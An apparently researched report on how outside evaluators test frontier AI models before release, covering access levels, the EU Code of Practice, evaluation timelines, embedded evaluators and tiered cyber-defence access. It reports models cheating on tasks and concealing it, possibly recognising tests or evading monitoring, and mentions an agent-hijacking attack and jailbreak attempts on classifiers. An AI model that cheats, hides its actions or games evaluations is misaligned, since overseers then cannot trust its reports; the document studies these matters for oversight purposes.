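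Evaluators can use fine-tuning to test whether a model has a suppressed ability. They train the model briefly on examples of a task it appears unable to do, then test it again. If a handful of examples produces strong performance, the model probably had the ability already. If it takes thousands, the training may have taught the model something new, and the result would be a poor guide to what the original model could do. Evaluators can check for this by training a weaker model on the same examples and seeing whether it improves as much.

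With access to activations, an evaluator can look for signs that don't appear in the model's output. For example, the evaluator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the internal pattern that accompanies lying, and then check for that pattern during a dangerous-capability test. The evaluator can also add a chosen set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards or away from a behaviour such as caution. Gradients can help the evaluator find a backdoor trigger that they would be unlikely to type by chance.

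Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that white-box methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses entirely. Che and colleagues tampered with models' internals and obtained more robust results than from queries alone. This is good evidence that queries can miss things. However, white-box methods had proved useful on open models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed one. It is therefore still uncertain how much deep access would add to a test of a current frontier model if evaluators already had a helpful-only version with the classifiers off.

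Evaluators can also reduce false negatives without deeper access. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer that grants white-box access but keeps a low usage limit could still get a falsely reassuring result.

Some serious faults lie outside the model, and access to its internals does little to reveal them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, through early access, CAISI came to understand the architecture of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released product that at first looked useless to an attacker. It combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could take remote control of the computers the agent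 was using.

### Three access levels and the information that goes with them

Charnock and colleagues group the functions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and pair each level with information about the model. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | API queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities); fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to classifiers |
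| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics included; subjects covered in safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment settings | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
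| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including any conflicts | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

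Information about the system prompt and the developer's own tests affects how an evaluator interprets a result. If the system prompt tells the model not to discuss a subject, for example, the model's silence is weak evidence of what it knows. Information about the developer's tests can reveal conflicting results. OpenAI once told METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. METR could not check that statement as it could have checked a full report.

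However, more information does not make up for shallow access. Charnock and colleagues argue that even an evaluator with the entire training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries. Information is also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it.

The access-level labels are imprecise. AL1 is supposed to provide "minimal" information, yet it includes the design and performance figures of safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as "substantial". Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but place raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2 instead of AL1. If an agreement promised only "AL1 access", the two sides could therefore disagree about what the evaluator would receive, so listing each function by name is safer.

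### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to interpret the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code through which developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. A developer may meet this standard through best practice, which is what developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce these risks. It may also use the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice, or more innovative methods that go further still.

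Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, but say that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

The Code's text suggests that AL1 is too low for many new models. Its first recital, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning, which the proposed scheme places in AL2, as an example of how to achieve it.

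Appendix 3.4 of the Code says evaluation teams must have "adequate access" to the model, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. This list puts activations and gradients, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3, alongside functions they put in AL1. Because of the phrase "as appropriate", evaluators are not entitled to everything on the list. The Code requires a judgement about whether each function is suitable and necessary for the risk in question, and a developer could not settle that by choosing a level in advance. Appendix 3.4 also treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

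These terms apply to independent external evaluators under Appendix 3.5. A developer does not need such evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model that meets the Code's tests, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The appendix also forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. This guards against developers training their models to pass the tests, but it also limits the logs they can use to notice misuse.

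The Code requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and this rule is a more practical guide to choosing functions. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model through an API, evaluators should be able to fine-tune it too. If the main threat is a user typing prompts into a hosted model, there is a stronger case for first granting the helpful-only version and a large number of requests. A developer that wants to know what would happen if its weights leaked needs evaluators who can do what a thief could do, including changing the model.

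### Developers' objections and testing on their servers

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that evaluators could steal or reconstruct the model. Log-probabilities carry more information than text, and Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues cite other research in which activations and gradients helped attackers recover parameters or even weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

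Deeper access also takes staff time. Staff have to build the interface, set up the safeguards and answer the evaluator's questions, and those with the necessary experience may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. These would reduce the work, but a developer that has never offered fine-tuning on an unreleased model would still have to build a way to provide it.

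The main response to the fear of theft is to extend structured access to the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when an evaluator can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The evaluator sends a program to the developer's servers, where it reads or changes the model's internals and returns the results. A probe, for instance, might return one score for each answer and leave millions of activations on the server.

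Some risk of reverse engineering remains, because the results themselves carry information about the model. The developer could limit the number of results or add random noise to them. Either step would make the evaluator's measurements less precise, and precision is the reason for granting log-probabilities.

Evaluators also need to protect their tests, because a developer that runs them on its own servers can see them and might use them to prepare its next model. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that decrypts data only inside itself, is meant to protect both the model and the tests. It can produce a signed statement of which program it is running, which both parties check. The developer loads the encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted tests, and only the results they have agreed on leave the enclave. The Code recommends similar hardware for protecting the weights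 of unreleased models while they are in use.

The functions in AL2 are better tested than those in the other arrangements. OpenAI previously offered fine-tuning on custom data and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues conclude that frontier developers could provide AL2 today. Their evidence comes from public documents, and some of it concerns models much less capable than current ones, so it shows more about technical feasibility than about the risk a developer would take now.

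There is much less experience with deeper testing. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described evaluation at the developer's premises as the preferred format but currently unfeasible. Charnock and colleagues list secure enclaves among the existing safeguards that could make AL2 safe, but write that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time, which would be awkward for an evaluation that runs for weeks.

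## Setting how long an evaluation may run

Developers and evaluators may report the length of an evaluation as the time the evaluator had access, the time it spent testing, or the time from first access to release. These figures can differ by a week or more for one model, as they do for GPT-5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, dates METR's first access to 10 July 2025 and its preliminary results to 1 August, and METR put its evaluation at three weeks. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first received it. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. METR's access therefore probably had a gap or ended before the release.

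### Documented access windows

The table below separates the three measures. Most of it comes from miclchen's list, which a language model researched and miclchen spot-checked and corrected. miclchen advises using the original documents for verified figures. Two entries have better support. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the Future of Life Institute gives the same starting date as the list for AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided but not how long METR had them.

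The last column counts weekdays, ignoring public holidays. It shows the most time that the evaluator can have had for testing.

| Model | Evaluator | Access | Testing | First access to release | Weekdays, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | From 3 September 2024 | Until 9 September | 9 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated | 11 or 15 |
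| GPT-5 | METR | From 10 July 2025 | Three weeks | 28 days | 17, to preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | From 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | From 4 November 2025 | Two weeks | 14 days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | From 13 November 2025 | 8 days | 11 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2–3 days of deliberate attacks | Not stated | 5 |
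| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January 2026 | Not stated | 12 days | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Not stated | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Not stated | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

METR's access to GPT-5 was the longest of these windows, and AISI's access to Opus 4.6 was the shortest. The list covers only disclosed windows, so it may not represent the industry. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that one evaluator had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm these figures.

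Several evaluation periods ended only a few days before the model's release. METR finished testing o1-preview on a Monday, and OpenAI released it that Thursday. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended on a Thursday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. METR sent OpenAI its draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Friday 14 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company's account of the model's tests and safeguards, came out the following Tuesday. A developer that learns of a serious problem one or two working days before a planned release can postpone the release, but otherwise has little time to confirm the finding or fix the problem.

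### The norm of 20 business days

The best-known standard for how long an evaluation may run is in Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice. As reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new that method is. The appendix gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

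Twenty business days is therefore an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum. A developer could defend a shorter window for a familiar test on a familiar kind of model, and an evaluator could ask for a longer one if the test has to be invented. Charnock and colleagues at one point say the Code requires 20 days, which goes further than its text.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, applies the same number to fewer cases. According to the sentence miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems", and the standard does not apply that number to minor updates.

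The Code's standard of rigour helps explain the figure. In its glossary, the European Commission lists ways to show that a result is accurate, including large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of what the model did. An evaluator can do very little of this in three working days.

The Code exempts a developer from any outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if the developer searches for an evaluator and fails to find one. To use the first exception, the developer must know the existing model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would add such risk. A model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR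 judged a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, might qualify, though OpenAI had METR test it anyway.

The Code's example of an adequate search for evaluators is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A 20-day evaluation can follow, so a developer that relies on a public call has to start at least eight weeks before release. If the search fails, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

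### A 20-day plan and what a shorter window removes

The plan below is invented, but its stages follow the Code's wording. Some stages take almost as long in a short evaluation as in a long one. Evaluators must connect their test software to the developer's API before testing, and they must record their findings.

| Stage | Work | 20 days | 10 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Open accounts, connect test software, make trial runs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
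| Elicitation | Try prompts, tools and further training until scores stop rising | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs | Carry out the main tests, with repeats | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Checking | Read transcripts, repair faulty tasks, run them again | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Report | Write up, answer the developer's confidentiality review | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three middle stages take 15 days in the long plan and 2 in the short one, so cutting the window to a quarter of its length cuts the testing to about an eighth. In the short plan, the evaluators run the tests they brought, using prompts they wrote for an earlier model, and report whatever scores result. If the developer has also granted fine-tuning access, which is part of access level AL2, they have no time to use it.

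Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 60 of 100 attack tasks. The model solves 50 in the first runs and 58 after six days of elicitation. The evaluators check the remaining failures and find that five came from faults in their own software. Once they fix these faults, the model solves four of the five tasks, for a total of 62. The five-day evaluation would have reported 50, and the developer would have released the model without the safeguards.

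Checking an evaluation can change its result substantially, as METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its initial estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. After reading failed runs, METR identified seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

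Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's staff read the flagged runs and confirmed that 14 involved cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Neither correction would have changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds it was studying.

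Cheating affected the results far more with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Four more days of reading transcripts might not have produced one, since 270 hours is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Evaluators would need new, longer tasks, which take time to build.

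The developer can make up for some lost time by raising the evaluator's rate limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, so one attempt at each of the 90 tasks that METR drew from its main set could use up to 2.88 billion tokens. Under a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute, using that many would take 48 hours, which is all the time the short plan allows for runs. Doubling the cap would halve the time. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it gives evaluators higher quotas than customers but still caps them. A higher limit does not help people read transcripts faster or think of better prompts.

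Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat failed runs, but they assume that short and long evaluations have the same number of staff. A larger team could do some of this work in parallel, though it would have to be in place before the evaluation began. For evaluators who cannot get more people or time, AISI passes on advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, to establish first which results matter for the decision. With two days for runs, that may mean choosing one test whose result could delay the release instead of five tests that could not.

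### What METR and Apollo did with the time they had

METR had preliminary results 17 weekdays after it first got access to GPT-5, which is when report writing begins in the 20-day plan. This left time for work that a one-week evaluation would probably have had to omit. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It concluded that this was unlikely, and the review also detected many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a new checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

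In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the GPT-5 evaluation was more meaningful than those of past models. She credited both increased access and better evaluation methods, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer window alone. OpenAI had three full working days between METR's preliminary results and the release.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, had a worse experience with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on the Monday, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, which miclchen quotes, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

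AISI and CAISI both tested the same model in a week or less. What they could learn in that time depended heavily on the tests they already had. Cyberattack tasks can be reused on one model after another with few changes, but tests for deception go out of date when models learn to recognise them. Apollo had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested. The Code links the length of an evaluation to the novelty of its method for cases like this, when evaluators need new tests and a short window does the most damage.

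Apollo's decision at least avoided false reassurance. An evaluator under pressure to produce a result could have run its old tests and reported finding little deception. Readers of a system card should therefore not assume that an evaluator with access to the model reached a conclusion about it.

### Why developers keep windows short

A four-week evaluation that starts when the model is finished delays the release by four weeks, and a rival may release first. The developer can avoid most of this delay by giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint and letting them work alongside its own testers.

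Evaluations also take up the developer's staff time. During two weeks of METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI staff set up access to two checkpoints, provided versions that displayed their reasoning, answered the most critical parts of METR's checklist and warned METR about a bug. Most of these tasks arise once per evaluation, however long it lasts. Supervision and troubleshooting, however, increase with the length of access, and Charnock and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of longer access.

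Longer access also increases the security risk, because a stolen login remains useful for longer. The developer can reduce this risk by closing access when the runs and checks are complete, which is after day 17 in the 20-day plan. The developer could reopen the account if a question came up while the report was being written.

Charnock and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that the model may change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer describe what the developer releases. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows this happening within two weeks:

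| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR receives a version of it with visible reasoning |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

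Except where it says otherwise, METR used only results collected after the warning. It had at most three working days to repeat its tests before sending its preliminary report. If the window had closed on 11 November, METR could not have repeated them, and its report would have described a checkpoint that may have been faulty. The episode therefore supports keeping a window open until the final version is stable more than it supports shortening the window.

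METR's work on the early checkpoint was still useful because METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading that checkpoint's failed runs, and could then correct for them in the final results. In the 20-day plan, evaluators could likewise do set-up and elicitation on an early version during the first eight days. The developer would then have to leave the final version unchanged for the remaining 12 days.

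Evaluators can also run the same tasks on both versions to see whether earlier results still hold, but this catches only large changes. Suppose each version attempts 100 tasks once and solves about 60. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A change of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Four attempts at each task would bring that down to about 7 points, at four times the cost.

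A developer also cannot choose to assess only an early checkpoint. For most purposes in the Code, the European Commission defines a "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least safeguarded and the most widely used. If training continues after the evaluators finish, the released version may be more advanced than anything they tested.

### Continuous access and embedded evaluators

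An embedded evaluator keeps access to a developer's models and records between releases, instead of getting a new access window for each release. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

Such an evaluator would see checkpoints as they appeared and could do the set-up and much of the elicitation before the developer set a release date. It could also spend months on the kind of experiment that Apollo had no time to develop. And it could examine models used internally, including some that the developer may never release.

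Internal use matters because some risks arise before release or do not depend on it. For example, METR studies whether AI systems could greatly speed up AI research inside a company or sabotage the company's work. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour, which included cheating and concealing what it had done, because OpenAI would then probably have noticed anything worse. If later models seem to misbehave less, however, they may have improved, or they may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR believes evaluators could not tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

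Before the pledges, METR had begun to move away from testing one model at a time. In its November 2025 progress report, it planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole, drawing on capability tests, evidence from real-world use and information from the companies (METR, 2025). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes that developers let it analyse incidents inside the company, whether internal AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up AI development. It lists two risk assessment exercises, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. The second began before the September pledges, so they cannot explain why it started. Each exercise lasts a few months, which is closer to a long access window than to continuous access.

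Working so closely with a developer could compromise the evaluator's independence. Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Someone who works in the developer's offices, on its computers and with its permission may find it hard to meet this standard. Payment arrangements vary. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and tokens, while Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside evaluators for their time.

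Control over publication is likely to be harder to settle. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An embedded evaluator would learn much more non-public information, so under the same terms the developer could block more of its conclusions, unless the contract guaranteed the evaluator's right to publish them with the confidential details removed.

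Continuous access also needs more protection than a two-week window, because people tend to forget to close logins that have no end date. The evaluator would still need time with the final checkpoint before each release. The 20-day plan allows 12 days for this, covering runs, checking and reporting.

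## Dividing users into tiers at deployment

Once a model is on sale, most of the limits apply to customers. A developer sorts its customers into access tiers and requires more proof of identity and purpose for less restricted tiers. Everyone in a tier receives the same functions and safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both built such tiers, mainly for cybersecurity, where defenders often have to ask for the same things as attackers.

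### Two ways to build a tier

A developer can create a tier by changing the safety classifiers around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Approved organisations use Mythos 5, which runs without the cyber safeguards.

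Because each classifier covers one subject, the developer can remove them separately. Anthropic planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. The design's weakness is that anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers has Mythos 5 without being vetted. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

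A developer can also train a variant of the model to refuse less, as OpenAI has done starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that security teams had been complaining of high refusal rates across frontier models. Classifiers cause only some of those refusals, and the rest come from the models' own training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference by counting how often each model complied with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

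| Model and safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant trained from Sol | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol refused nearly all of them on its own. The filters matter more for milder requests, which Sol would otherwise answer. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, and the percentages measure how often a model complied, not how often its attack would have worked.

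A separately trained variant takes more work to assess and protect than tiers that share one model. OpenAI had to assess GPT-5.6-Cyber separately under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities. It rated the variant High for cyber, below the top level of Critical, and released it with a full system card still to come. Anthropic could apply its alignment results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. The developer of a variant must also protect a second set of weights, which would be more useful to a thief than the ordinary set.

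Further training can change both what a model is able to do and what it is willing to do. OpenAI intended the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. By June, OpenAI was launching a full version that scored 85.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. But Sol did better on a harder one in its standard setting, and in a test that included writing up the flaws it found. Someone admitted to the most restricted tier may therefore still want the ordinary model for some jobs.

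### The same request at different tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two linked requests to show what each of its three access levels adds. In the first, the user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, the system either blocks the chat or declines and offers a safer alternative, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit for it.

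The user then asks the model to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live site and tests it by taking over the local test server. Neither request includes evidence that the user has permission to attack the website. At this level, OpenAI relies on vetting the account holder beforehand and monitoring what they do afterwards.

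In August OpenAI published responses from four settings to a request for a program that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Sol refused with its filters on and off, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Cookies often keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a program to take over accounts. In May OpenAI had said that trusted access would continue to block credential theft, among other activities. However, a hired security tester may have a good reason to want the same program.

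### Anthropic's tiers, from Glasswing to open applications

When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, bringing the total to about 50, not the 40 that AFP reported.

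Two months later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not list. Neither announcement sets an end date or renewal date for access.

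The release of Fable 5 a week after this expansion gave everyone else most of the same model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share would vary widely between users, from possibly none for a novelist to nearly all for a virologist, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, along with some legitimate security work, to the older model.

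Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants on 6 October 2026, after the US government's export order temporarily took both models offline in June. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms, which cover Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards and Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5 onwards. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

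| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Penetration testing, building attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
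| Evidence, besides identity | A description of the applicant's security work | Proof of an established testing team or firm, such as a recognised accreditation | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of work that the Red Team tier blocks |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running late | None |

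Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The biology safeguards stay on, and even approved users should expect some false alarms from the cyber safeguards.

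An applicant can meet all of these conditions and still be rejected. Anthropic stated in an October version of the terms that it also considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, but existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models.

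Anthropic does not publish an expiry or renewal date for these grants or the number of people who hold them, and it reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time. Until 15 December 2026, programs can connect under Defense Access only with API keys (passwords used by software) that expire within seven days. After that date, the tier allows no API keys, and users need a sign-in method that a fake login page cannot capture. These rules reduce the harm from stolen credentials, but they do not address customers that have been sold or have stopped doing security work since Anthropic approved them. A yearly renewal would probably catch those changes.

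### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and at first relied on automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber at the same time and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

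Members receive fewer refusals when they look for software flaws, analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs or check that a fix works. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would still block requests to deploy malware, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive, to support authorised penetration testing and similar work, and OpenAI at first offered it only to those responsible for critical infrastructure.

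In August OpenAI added two tiers under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level filters, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red gives access to the specially trained models, for teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks. Both are open to individuals and organisations, whereas Anthropic's two higher tiers exclude individuals. Applicants go through identity checks, sign legal statements and accept restrictions on use, and OpenAI monitors what they do. The series has since continued, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber in a benchmark comparison from November.

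For individuals, the identity check includes a government ID and bank-style know-your-customer screening. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Members without one have only standard access to ChatGPT's models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey deadline is the closest thing to an expiry date in OpenAI's published terms. OpenAI did not state in its May or August announcement when membership ends or must be renewed, or how many people it has admitted.

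### Biology

Anthropic later started a similar programme for the life sciences. When it released Fable 5, it said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. One reason was a test on a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models were better than models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

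This caution limited which models biologists could use. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic offered university laboratories credits and accounts but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models for the time being. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

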